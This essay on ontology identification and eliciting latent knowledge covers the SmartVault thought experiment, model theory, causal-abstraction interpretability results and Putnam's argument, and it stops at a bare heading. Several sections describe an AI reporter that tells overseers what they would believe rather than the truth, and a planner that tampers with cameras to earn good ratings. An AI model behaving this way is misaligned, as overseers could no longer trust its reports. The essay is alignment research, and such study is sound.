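# Ontology identification: whether an AI's true answers mean what the questioner means

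## The predictor, the reporter and the question about the diamond

Ontology identification is the problem of finding which of an AI model's internal states correspond to which human concepts. An ontology here is the set of objects, properties and relations that a person or model uses to represent the world. Humans represent a room as walls, chairs and the people in it. A neural network trained to forecast events in the same room may represent it quite differently, because its training rewards good forecasts regardless of which concepts produce them. The difference becomes a practical problem when someone asks the network a question in plain English and wants the answer to be about the chairs.

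Ontology identification is part of a larger problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a trained model to tell us what it has worked out about things we cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out both problems in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. They reserve "ontology identification" for the case where the AI predicts by inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, so that the main challenge is to find the correspondence. A second difficulty is that a network may learn goal-directed processes of its own. They were very unsure how much of the remaining work was ontology identification, and wrote that it might be 50% or 5%.

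The worry is older than 2021. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, and picked diamond because what counts as diamond is physically clear. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks the two worlds equally even though the difference matters a great deal to them. Christiano and colleagues regard that problem as essentially the same as ontology identification, and they name Peter de Blanc's paper on "ontological crises" as the first write-up they know of. They mostly made the problem more precise, by considering a model trained by gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters to reduce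 its errors) and asking it a question whose right answer is obvious to anyone who can see what happened.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief. So the owner trains a *predictor*, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts the footage that would follow. People rate forecast footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a planner searches for action sequences whose forecasts have high predicted ratings. People only have to judge how the result looks, so they don't need to understand the actions, many of which are far too complicated to follow.

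But a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake can produce the same footage as one that stops the thief, and so get the same rating. In Astral Codex Ten's retelling, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. On that account, the system is doing what it was trained to do, because training only rewarded footage that people like, and the photograph supplies it. The obvious remedy is more cameras, perhaps watching one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but will not rely on it, because it may fail against a system that plans far better than its owners, and because an arms race with one's own security system seems a bad position.

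Christiano and colleagues look to the predictor instead. Suppose a plan tampers with the camera, the feed shows a peaceful room for an hour, and then the tampering stops and an empty pedestal appears. A predictor that correctly forecasts all of this, including the empty pedestal, must carry information about the tampering in its internal states. In this sense it "knows" about the tampering. They acknowledge that they have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs that together make a strong case for it: the question concerns something definite in the world, some feature of the model's computation tracks that thing, the tracking helps explain why the forecasts succeed, and the model can predict how people use the relevant words.

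They also restrict themselves to easy questions, and call this "narrow" elicitation. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off has plainly removed it. It is harder to say whether someone who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years has removed it, and narrow elicitation leaves that case out.

To get at the predictor's information, the owner adds a second output, or "head", to the network. This head, called the *reporter*, shares all the computation that goes into the forecast. It reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions in human language. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and trust the answer, the planner could reject every plan for which the answer was "no". Tampering would then no longer help a plan get chosen, even if the owner did not understand how the tampering worked.

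The same need arises wherever a system knows more than the people who oversee it. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI systems building a factory so complicated that no human can tell whether it will make weapons. People who judge such a project by how it looks can catch only visible failures. Christiano and colleagues suggest that optimists about alignment tend to hope either that honest answering will turn out to be easy or that we can manage with weaker systems until something better comes along. Nobody they had spoken to thought it would be fine never to have the answers. They also think narrow answers may help a great deal, because people who can find out whether they are really safe can leave the harder questions about what they want to their later, wiser selves. This hope concerns a whole strategy and is much less secure than the vault example.

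### Two Bayes nets

To say exactly how a reporter could go wrong, one needs a picture of what is going on inside the predictor. Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first, and no path of arrows leads back to where it began. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. Each variable has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of its parents, and multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

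Pr(v₁, …, vₙ) = Pr(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × Pr(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

Inference means fixing the observed variables and working out the probabilities of the others. This can take a lot of computation, because it amounts to searching for the best explanations of the observations.

In the test case, the predictor's net has the action sequence at the top and two videos, before and after, at the bottom. In between are variables, or nodes, at every level of detail, from whether the diamond is in the room down to the voltage on some wire. The predictor takes the first video and the actions as given, infers the rest, and outputs the second video. The person who labels the training data has a different net, with nodes for the things people talk about. The labeller sees both videos and the list of actions and infers from them where the diamond is.

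Real networks are surely messier than these nets. Christiano and colleagues agree, but reply that a training method meant to work however the predictor turns out must at least work in this simpler case. They expect messiness to make honest reporting harder, if anything. The nets seem legitimate as a way of refuting proposals, but they give no estimate of how often the problem would arise in networks people actually train.

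### The direct translator and the human simulator

The *direct translator* is the reporter we want. After the predictor finishes its inference, the translator computes each human node it needs from the predictor's nodes. For example, the human might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor instead has one node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. The translator searches the positions for the diamond, checks which of the human's values covers that position, and sets the human node accordingly. It then answers from the human nodes, as a person would.

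The *human simulator* takes only the first video, the actions and the forecast of the second video from the predictor. It feeds these to a copy of the human's inference procedure and reports the conclusion. It therefore fills in the human's net with what the human would believe after watching the recording, rather than with what the human ought to believe, as the translator does.

Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, showing the diamond in its place, and walks out with the real one. If the screen rips before the recording ends, the human simulator and the direct translator both answer "no" when asked whether the diamond is in the room. The human simulator does so because the labeller would see the tear and conclude that the diamond is gone, and the direct translator does so because the diamond is in the robber's pack. If the screen holds, the direct translator still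 answers "no", but the human simulator answers "yes" because the labeller would conclude that the diamond is still there.

An example with invented numbers shows how confident that "yes" can be. Suppose that in the labeller's net, the chance of a theft is 1%, and the chance that a theft would leave the footage looking normal is 2%. Without a theft, the footage always looks normal. The labeller sees normal footage and can't interpret the actions, so the labeller's probability of a theft is 0.01 × 0.02 divided by (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99), or about 1 in 5,000. The predictor's net includes the screen and what this sequence of actions does with it, so the predictor might put the same probability at 99%. The labeller has reasoned correctly, but the labeller's net lacks the relevant facts, and a reporter that copies the labeller will answer without them too.

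Christiano and colleagues first consider training the reporter on scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Every such scene is like the one with the ripped screen, so both reporters fit the labels equally well. A section below covers this difficulty. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the same two names for the reporters to introduce the problem, while other authors call the second one an "evaluation simulator", since the checker need not be human.

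The definition of the direct translator depends on functions from the predictor's nodes to the human's, but Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they cannot say precisely what these functions should do, or even why we should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that each net predicts well because it somehow corresponds to reality, so translating means going from the predictor's net to reality and from reality to the human's net. This sounds unproblematic for coordinates and a diamond, but less so as the two nets differ more.

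### Ways for concepts to fail to match

An *ontology mismatch* occurs when human and model concepts do not correspond one to one. The coordinates are a mild example, because the human concept "in the vault" covers many positions and the translator only has to know which ones. Physics offers deeper examples. The model might represent the world as atoms where people think of rigid bodies, or as vibrating strings where people think of the particles of the standard model. Christiano and colleagues find these cases useful to picture but unlikely to occur. If one did occur, they expect the translation would be relatively easy to pick out.

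A mismatch can also arise because the model's concepts are coarser than ours. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a system that makes long-range forecasts from alien principles about memes and sociology, which never mention what any individual believes or prefers. If asked whether your neighbour wants to move house, the system may forecast very well what your neighbour would *say*, since speech is observable and the system can derive forecasts of it. The paper holds that a translation into facts about individuals should exist, but that it may be far from anything the system ordinarily computes to make forecasts. A reporter that predicts human statements instead would look just as good, which makes the human simulator a more natural mistake here than in the vault example.

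They worry most about a mismatch that is harder to describe, where the model's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not be anything we would call concepts. For example, a model might reason directly from a tangle of correlations, or mix its rules for how to think with its beliefs about particular things. Their evidence, which dates from 2021, is thin. They note that researchers could recognise some structures inside large language models but failed to recognise many others, and they allow that such models may think mostly in human concepts that we have yet to find. Experiments are needed to answer the question.

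### Honest answers and true answers

Calling the direct translator "honest" could mean that it meets either of two standards, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines formally. Let Y be the variable the question is about, here the diamond's location. The answer "y" is *truthful* if Y equals y. It is *honest* if, given what the system has observed, no other value of Y is more probable than y according to the system's own model of the world.

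Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen mistakenly report offside, the referee believes them and gives offside, so his call is honest but untruthful. A second referee has perfect linesmen but is convinced that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report and is also honest but untruthful. Had he followed the report against his own belief, he would have been truthful but dishonest.

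Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, draw the same distinction and add a third term, *undeluded*, for a system that believes only true things. For rules that society might impose on AI systems, they prefer truthfulness to honesty because people can check whether a statement is true without first deciding what it means for a machine to believe something. A rule that required only honesty would also leave a loophole, because a system rewarded for saying something false could comply by coming to believe it, which they call "strategic delusion".

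The vault case supports the opposite conclusion, because nobody can compare the answer with the diamond. The diamond's location is a *latent variable*, a fact the questioner cannot observe directly. Friedl and colleagues stress that it may be latent for the machine too. They describe a drone that streams camera images and laser range measurements to a human operator. Both receive the same data, but the operator cannot read the laser points, so the drone has a much better idea of how far away things are. Even so, one can reasonably ask the drone only for its best guess.

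The two standards coincide under some conditions. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a system's observations are enough to determine Y, then above some threshold of capability its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which an answer affects only the system's own reward. It shows that this threshold exists but not where it is, and it does not apply to the first referee, whose information was not good enough.

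Honesty in this sense is also a fairly weak demand. If a system assigns a 40% probability to the diamond being in the vault, 35% to the robber's pack and 25% to another country, it can honestly answer "in the vault" without telling the owner how uncertain it is. A single honest answer also doesn't show which reporter gave it, since the human simulator's "no" was both honest and true when the screen ripped.

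Friedl and colleagues openly make an assumption that matters more for ontology identification: the system's model and the real environment contain the same variables, and each question picks out one of them in a language that the questioner and the system share. This sets ontology mismatch aside. Under the assumption, an honest answer is the value to which the system assigns the highest probability. The predictor that tracks matter at coordinates has no variable for where the diamond is, so the most probable answer is undefined until somebody translates the question into the variables the predictor does have. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer could mean when the question maps to nothing in the system's model.

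## Truth under some interpretation and truth under the intended one

To translate a question into the predictor's variables, a reporter must pair words such as "diamond" and "vault" with parts of the predictor's internal state. Logicians have defined exactly how such a pairing makes sentences true or false. Under their definition, a great many pairings make the same sentences true, so a reporter's answers can be true under its own pairing but useless to the person asking.

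### Truth in a structure

A first-order *language* has logical words ("not", "and", "every", "some", "equals"), names for individual things, and predicates for properties and relations. It may also have function symbols, such as "the owner of". For example, a small language might have the names "the diamond", "the vault" and "the screen" and the predicate "is in". These names and this predicate have no meaning until somebody interprets them.

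A *domain* is any non-empty set of objects. An *interpretation* assigns each name an object from the domain, each predicate the set of objects, or of ordered pairs of objects, that the predicate holds of, and each function symbol a function on the domain. A domain together with an interpretation is a *structure*.

Rules of the kind that the logician Alfred Tarski worked out in the 1930s then determine whether a sentence is true in a structure. "The diamond is in the vault" is true if the pair (object named by "the diamond", object named by "the vault") belongs to the set assigned to "is in". "Not S" is true if S is false, and "S and T" is true if both parts are. "Everything is heavy" is true if every object in the domain belongs to the set assigned to "heavy". A structure *satisfies* a set of sentences if all of them are true in it. Logicians also call such a structure a "model" of the sentences,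 a sense unrelated to trained models.

Under the intended interpretation, "the diamond" names the diamond. But the rules also work if the domain contains only the numbers 4, 7 and 9. Suppose "the diamond" names 7, "the vault" names 4, "the screen" names 9, and "is in" applies only to the pair (7, 4). Then "the diamond is in the vault" is true and "the screen is in the vault" is false, although the domain contains no gem or building. Model-theoretic truth is truth under a given interpretation, intended or not.

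### Training as a search for a dictionary

One response to Christiano and colleagues restates their problem in these terms. The teacher's answers are a set of sentences, Γ, in a formal version of English, and the predictor's internal states are the domain. The reporter supplies the interpretation, so training the reporter amounts to searching for a dictionary under which the sentences in Γ are true.

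The author grants, for the sake of argument, that training is certain to produce an honest translator, meaning a reporter that looks up each word, reads off the truth value and never adjusts the result to please the teacher. The author also treats the network as if it held neat propositions, each either true or false, and acknowledges that this is an idealisation. Even under these assumptions, the author concludes that training will by default select a dictionary other than the intended one.

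The first premise is that all the feedback comes from the teacher. A system that translates French into English can be trained on sentence pairs matched by bilingual speakers. Nobody can supply such pairs for the predictor, and nothing in training shows when a dictionary mistranslates it. The second premise is that if one dictionary makes Γ true, many do, and that their number grows as the predictor gets bigger relative to Γ. The third is that teachers make mistakes. Wherever the teacher is wrong, the intended dictionary makes a sentence in Γ false, and a dictionary that makes it true scores better. Training therefore gives the intended dictionary no advantage over its rivals when the teacher is right, and favours the rivals when the teacher is wrong.

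Each answer concerns a particular run of the predictor, with its own footage and internal states, so Γ divides into batches, each with its own domain. The author doubts that this complication affects the argument. But the difficulty of the search depends on whether the dictionary may change from run to run, because finding a new dictionary for every run is far easier than finding one rule that works for all of them.

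The argument predicts that training may produce any of three unwanted reporters. One uses a *scrambled dictionary*, which might pair "diamond" with the predictor's representation of eggs. This could happen because eggs and diamonds appeared together by chance in the training scenes, or because two parts of the predictor have the same structure, as when an unlabelled diagram of the solar system could pass for a diagram of an atom. More data will break accidental correlations, and few things in the physical world have exactly the same structure. But testing the reporter on consequences of the training answers can't expose a scrambled dictionary, because any structure that satisfies Γ also satisfies everything that follows logically from Γ.

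A *second-hand simulator* is a reporter that uses the predictor's own model of people. Its dictionary pairs "the diamond is in the vault" with the predictor's representation of the teacher concluding that it is. It translates honestly by the definition above but gives the human simulator's answers. Developers could penalise reporters that draw on only a small part of the predictor, but this would fail if the predictor's model of people was spread through the whole network, or if the reporter did some pointless processing of the other parts. The author sets this case aside because not every predictor models people. That seems too quick, since language models learn to predict human writing, and modelling the people who write it would help them do so.

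The author worries most about a *Gödelizer*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. This is a reporter that works out what the teacher would say, constructs a dictionary that makes that answer true of the predictor's states, and then reports the answer. It may use a different dictionary for the next question. The author admits that this looks contrived, since a reporter that already has the teacher's answer gains nothing by building a dictionary for it. But the author replies that a network might learn to construct dictionaries for unseen answers without separately learning to predict those answers, and offers this as a question for research. The Gödelizer is therefore a weak forecast of what training will produce, because any pressure to save computation would remove the dictionary and leave an ordinary human simulator. It is more useful as an illustration of how easily an answer can be true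 under some dictionary.

### What Gödel's theorem supplies and what it does not

The Gödelizer's second step relies on the completeness theorem, which Gödel proved in 1929. The theorem implies that every consistent set of first-order sentences, meaning one from which no contradiction follows, is satisfied by some structure, but it doesn't specify that structure's domain. The usual modern proof builds the domain from the language's own names, adding new ones as needed. The reporter can't build its domain this way, because its domain is the predictor's states.

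The theorem's conclusion can fail if the domain is fixed in advance. For example, "there are exactly three things" is consistent, but no domain of four objects satisfies it. Another example is the set of sentences "everything has something heavier than it", "nothing is heavier than itself" and "if one thing is heavier than a second, and the second is heavier than a third, then the first is heavier than the third". They are consistent, but only an infinite domain satisfies them, and a network running on a computer has finitely many states.

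However, the argument doesn't need Gödel for the answers a teacher usually gives, such as "The diamond is in the vault" and "the thief is not in the vault", because they contain no "every" or "some". If a consistent batch of such answers mentions k things, any domain of at least k objects can satisfy it. We can assign a different object to each thing (or the same object where the answers say that two things are identical), and then let each predicate hold of exactly the objects or pairs that the answers require.

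General sentences need a different construction, which carries a satisfying structure over to any other domain of equal size. Suppose a structure with domain M satisfies Γ, and let D be any set with as many objects as M. Pair the objects off one to one, and write f(m) for the partner in D of the object m in M. Then interpret the language on D as follows:

- A name that stands for m in M stands for f(m) in D.
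- A predicate holds of (f(m₁), …, f(mₙ)) in D exactly when it holds of (m₁, …, mₙ) in M.
- A function that takes m to m′ in M takes f(m) to f(m′) in D, and likewise for functions of several objects.

By definition, sentences without logical words now have the same truth values in D as in M. "Not" and "and" preserve the match, and so do "every" and "some", because the pairing leaves out no object on either side. So every sentence of the language has the same truth value in both structures, and D satisfies Γ too. The structure of 4, 7 and 9 came from this construction, with the diamond, the vault and the screen as the objects of M.

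The domain D can also be M itself with its objects reordered. Ten objects have 3,628,800 orderings, and each gives an interpretation under which all the same sentences are true, although some coincide if objects are interchangeable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam concluded from constructions like this that the truth of our sentences cannot by itself determine what our words refer to.

The construction is general because it lets a predicate such as "is in" stand for whatever set of pairs the matching produces, even if the predictor computes nothing corresponding to that set. One way to block it is to admit only relations that the predictor's own computation uses. A pairing then works only if it maps being in a vault, being heavier and so on onto relations the network computes, and most pairings won't. Another is to require a single dictionary for all runs, so that the reporter cannot choose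 a pairing after working out the teacher's answer. This would rule out the Gödelizer, but training evaluates only answers, and the author expects it to be hard to make a reporter settle on one dictionary. Developers could also limit the dictionary's complexity, or change an internal state and check that the predictor's forecasts change as the word's meaning requires.

None of these limits follows from requiring the answers to be true, so anyone who imposes one needs a separate reason to think it does not exclude the intended dictionary.

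### A predictor with three internal states

A small example shows how much a limit can matter. Suppose the predictor has three internal states, each either on or off: *a* is on when the diamond is present, *b* is on when the screen shows a diamond, and *c* is on when the alarm is off. A dictionary entry for "the diamond is in the vault" assigns true or false to each of the eight combinations of these states, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible entries. The correct label is "true" exactly when *a* is on, but the training scenes contain only the four combinations in which *a* and *b* agree.

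Training determines the answer for those four combinations but not for the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 entries fit every label. If the entry must be a single variable, only *a* and *b* remain, because *c* fails whenever the alarm is off and the diamond is gone. The table compares *a* and *b* with one of the more complicated entries. Each row covers two combinations, since the alarm can be on or off.

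| Diamond present (*a*) | Screen shows diamond (*b*) | In training | Answer from *a* | Answer from *b* | Answer from "*a* and *b*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The owner cares most about the third row, where the diamond is gone and the screen does not reveal this. Only four of the 16 entries give "no" for both combinations in that row. Two of these are *a* and "*a* and *b*". The second is wrong only when the diamond is safe but the screen does not show it.

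Limiting the dictionary to single variables therefore helps a great deal, but it leaves the two reporters that the owner most needs to tell apart, *a*, which gives the direct translator's answers, and *b*, which gives the human simulator's. A single correct label for the scene in the third row would rule out *b*. But a teacher who watches the screen would label it "yes", which rules out *a* instead.

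The limit can also exclude the right entry. Suppose the predictor replaces *a* with a variable *p*, which is on when the screen and the room disagree. The predictor still has the same information, since *p* and *b* together determine *a*. But no single variable stands for the diamond being present, and the only one that fits the training labels is *b*. The limit, which was chosen to remove bad dictionaries, therefore selects the human simulator. If the owner relaxes the limit enough to allow the intended entry, it also allows many of the others it had excluded.

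The number of possible entries grows very quickly with the size of the predictor. With n binary states there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible entries, and labelling m different combinations of states leaves 2^(2ⁿ − m). For example, with ten binary states and 500 labelled combinations, 2⁵²⁴ entries remain.

### Networks that count as implementing any algorithm

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms neural networks have learned, face the same choice about how much freedom to allow. Many of them use *causal abstraction*, which adds the test of changing an internal state and observing the result. An algorithm here is a diagram of steps, each of which computes a value from earlier ones. The algorithm abstracts a network if some map matches its steps to parts of the network's activity so that changing a step has the same effect on the output as changing the matching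 part.

For example, a network might receive four items and report whether two statements, "the first pair match" and "the second pair match", have the same truth value. One candidate algorithm computes the truth value of each statement separately and then compares the two. When both pairs match, the algorithm outputs "yes". Replacing the first statement's value with its value from another input, on which the first pair differ, changes the output to "no". The network passes one test if copying over the corresponding piece of its activity from that other input also changes its output to "no". The share of such tests that it passes is its *interchange intervention accuracy*.

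The corresponding piece can be spread across a layer instead of being a particular set of neurons. Researchers first apply a reversible function, the alignment map, to all the activity in the layer. They then overwrite some of the resulting numbers, reverse the map and let the network finish its computation. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, but in most published work it is, which roughly means that it can rotate the space of activity but can't bend it.

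Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test is empty. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that performs the task. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
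- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output, without a tie.
- The network is wide and deep enough to hold the algorithm's steps in their proper order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers interventions that copy in values some run could have produced. Its proof resembles the equal-size construction. Sutter and colleagues choose a map that gives every reachable pattern of activity its own list of numbers, any one of which identifies the whole pattern. Each number then carries all the information about the input, and a lookup table can read the value of any step in the algorithm from it. Overwriting some of the numbers creates combinations that no ordinary input produces. The map can send each new combination to any unused pattern of activity, so Sutter and colleagues choose one that leads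 to the output the algorithm requires. An unused pattern is always available because there are only countably many such combinations and uncountably many suitable patterns.

The theorem applies only to algorithms that give the same outputs as the network, so only the intermediate steps are unconstrained. The proof also treats activity as real numbers with unlimited precision, whereas a computer can represent only finitely many values. Sutter and colleagues concede that the second and third assumptions can fail in some settings, although they prove that the second holds almost surely before training for transformers, the usual architecture of language models. The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not whether anyone could find it from limited data.

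So they tried to find such maps by training. For a small network trained on the task with two pairs, they compared linear maps with reversible neural networks. With linear maps, the candidate algorithm from the example fitted the early layers well but the third layer much worse, which seemed to show where the network kept each intermediate result. This pattern disappeared with the more flexible maps, which gave close to perfect accuracy in every layer. For a less natural algorithm, which copies the first item and then does everything else in one step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. They attribute this to the maps still not being powerful enough.

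The results on untrained networks are more striking, because these networks cannot perform the task and the theorem therefore doesn't cover them. On the task with two pairs, the most flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random parameters. Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the candidate algorithm had a single intermediate step that records the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, although only the two largest models learned the task in training. A model with random parameters contains no procedure for deciding who receives the gift, so the map must have supplied it. A sufficiently flexible reporter could likewise supply a procedure that the predictor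 lacks.

Two other results make this less serious. When the test sentences used names that were not used to train the map, accuracy was low, so the map had not learned a general rule about name order. And in the 410-million-parameter model, which began to master the task around training step 3,000, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own performance improved, while the most flexible map was almost perfectly accurate from the start. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps show what the model has really learned, but say that they cannot justify it formally, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did.

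They also cite evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, such as the days of the week, which one language model arranges in a circle. This produces the dilemma in their title. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss what a network represents in another form, but if they drop that limit, they have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. The predictor with *p* in place of *a* has the same problem, since no linear rule recovers *a* from *p* and *b*.

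### Many explanations of one small network

Restricting the maps would be enough if it always left only one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Their maps were simple, in that ranges of a neuron's activity stood for "true" and "false".

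Researchers used two methods to look for explanations of how a network computes XOR. With the first, they looked for sub-networks that compute XOR on their own, then for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate such as AND or OR. They found 85 sub-networks that compute XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 explanations in all. With the second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 placements that passed every causal test, including some for each algorithm.

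As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid sub-networks in its last few layers alone.

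These counts overstate the problem for a reporter. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but if a predictor stores the diamond's location twice, a reporter can read either copy. Two dictionaries can also describe different inner steps without causing a problem, provided they give the same answers in every scene the owner will face, including scenes with tampering. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge something similar, that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. The networks were also tiny, but as they point out, we would need a reason to expect larger networks to have fewer explanations.

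Their result does undermine the hope that passing the causal tests, or being simplest, will pick out one dictionary. Neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and they ask whether it makes sense to reject a quite different account because it uses one more neuron. They suggest a stricter form of causal abstraction that must account for every state of the network. Given Sutter and colleagues' theorem, that proposal would also have to limit the maps it allows.

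### What the predictor believes and what is so

The author who made the logical argument proposes that the reporter should say what the predictor believes, right or wrong. Even if truth under some dictionary is too easy to achieve, the author thinks that training the reporter to say what is actually true would go too far. Nobody has a formal definition of this kind of truth that could be used in training. A reporter that found out for itself what happened in the vault would also be doing science, with great effort, when the owner only wanted a translator. And whenever it disagreed with the predictor, it would fail to reveal what the predictor had concluded. Under the author's proposal, the task is to find the intended meanings, given the words and the predictor's states, and the author holds that this does not involve truth at all.

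The author also thinks that Christiano and colleagues drifted from translation towards fact-finding as they tried successive strategies. But when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced their report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which is very close to the author's own target. The direct translator is also close to that target, since it reports the predictor's conclusions.

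One reason to care about the facts as well is that the owner wants to keep the diamond, and a faithful report of a mistaken belief won't help with that. A defender can reply that mistaken beliefs are a fault in the predictor, which better training should fix. The defender can add that, by Friedl and colleagues' theorem, honest and truthful answers coincide for capable systems whose observations settle the question. That reply is reasonable for the vault, where the predictor forecasts the tampering correctly, but weaker where the observations don't settle the question.

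A more serious objection is that beliefs may be harder to separate from facts than the proposal requires. To say that the predictor believes the diamond is gone, we must first decide that some state is about the diamond. In the three-state example, that state is *a* rather than *b* because *a* follows the diamond even when the screen is wrong. Christiano and colleagues include this kind of tracking among their signs of knowledge. But *a* and *b* always agree in the training scenes, so their activity there cannot show which is which. To tell them apart, someone has to compare them with the vault, or at least work out what turns each one on. So facts about the world seem to serve as evidence for the dictionary, even if the reporter's job is only to report beliefs.

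The author's remedy is to train the reporter on the judgements of interpretability experts, who would examine chosen parts of the predictor and say what each represents. This reporter would at least have to use the predictor's structure, although the author accepts that it would copy the experts' systematic mistakes. The experts would also need grounds for their judgements, and Méloux and colleagues found that thousands of incompatible explanations of a network of a few neurons can meet the criteria such experts usually apply.

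## What could fix the intended interpretation

An expert who says that some internal state stands for the diamond makes a claim about *reference*, the relation between a word or state and the thing it is about. Philosophers disagree about what makes such claims correct. Hilary Putnam argued in the late 1970s that, on one common view of language and the world, nothing makes them correct.

### An ideal theory that cannot be false

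Putnam calls the picture *metaphysical realism*. It holds that the world is as it is however anyone describes it, that each word stands in a definite relation to some part of it, and that even the best theory people could ever have might be false. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, argues that the last of these claims makes no sense. His argument has seven steps:

1. Take an ideal theory. It is consistent, complete, simple and plausible, and it predicts every observation correctly. Leave open whether it is true.
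2. The world contains infinitely many things, and the theory implies that it does.
3. A consistent theory of this kind has models of every infinite size, so one of them has exactly as many objects as the world has things.
4. Pair those objects off with the things in the world and carry the meanings of the words across. Under the resulting interpretation, the theory is true of the world.
5. This interpretation fits every observation, because the theory does, and it makes every sentence of the theory true.
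6. Nothing except observation and theory could make one interpretation the intended one.
7. So this interpretation has as good a claim as any other, and the ideal theory cannot be false.

Steps 3 and 4 are the completeness theorem and the equal-size construction from the previous section. Neither requires the theory to be ideal. Lewis (1984) points out in *Putnam's Paradox* that almost any world satisfies almost any theory, as long as the theory is consistent and the world has enough things in it. Realists have mostly attacked step 6.

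In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) traces the idea to the logician Thoralf Skolem. The axioms of set theory imply that some sets have too many members to pair off with the whole numbers. In 1922 Skolem pointed out that these axioms are also true in a structure that has only as many objects as there are whole numbers. This is possible because the structure leaves out the pairings that would show its sets to be small. So the axioms do not determine what mathematicians mean by a set, and Putnam asks whether anything else people say or do could determine it.

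The later paper also treats observation more carefully. Putnam supposes that we have observation words, such as "red", "hard" and "touches", and a correct record of which observable things each applies to. Any model of the ideal theory can then be adjusted to contain those things and agree with the record. But the record does not settle what "electron" stands for. If it covers only people's sensations, it does not settle what "cat" and "dog" stand for either. A labeller who watches the vault's footage has a record of this limited kind. It settles whether the picture shows something glittering on a pedestal, but not whether a diamond is there.

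### Swapping three objects

Putnam also has a simpler argument, which reassigns words among the objects we already have. Suppose the world contains only a diamond, a screen and a vault, and the diamond is in the vault. Now suppose we change what every word stands for by replacing the diamond with the screen, the screen with the vault, and the vault with the diamond throughout.

| Expression | Intended meaning | Swapped meaning |
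|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the screen |
| "the screen" | the screen | the vault |
| "the vault" | the vault | the diamond |
| "glitters" | applies to the diamond | applies to the screen |
| "is in" | applies to (diamond, vault) | applies to (screen, diamond) |

"The diamond glitters" is still true, because "the diamond" now names the screen and "glitters" now applies to it. "The diamond is in the vault" is still true, because "the vault" now names the diamond and "is in" now applies to the pair (screen, diamond). "The screen is in the vault" is false under both interpretations. Every other sentence in these words also keeps its truth value. Putnam's example exchanges cats and dogs and adjusts all the other words to match.

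This swap is harmless to the vault's owner if the reporter applies the same rule in every run. If a thief takes the diamond, the intended "is in" applies to no pair, so the swapped "is in", which the rule builds from it, applies to no pair either. Both interpretations give "no", so a reporter with the swapped dictionary would give exactly the direct translator's answers. The swap would matter only if someone used a single dictionary entry on its own, for instance to tell a planner which object to protect.

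The argument from the ideal theory is more worrying in practice, because it allows the sentences to be interpreted as true whatever the world is like. Under such an interpretation, "the diamond is in the vault" could be true even after the diamond is stolen. Someone who wants trustworthy answers therefore has to rule out fewer interpretations than a philosopher who wants to know what each word refers to.

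### "Just more theory"

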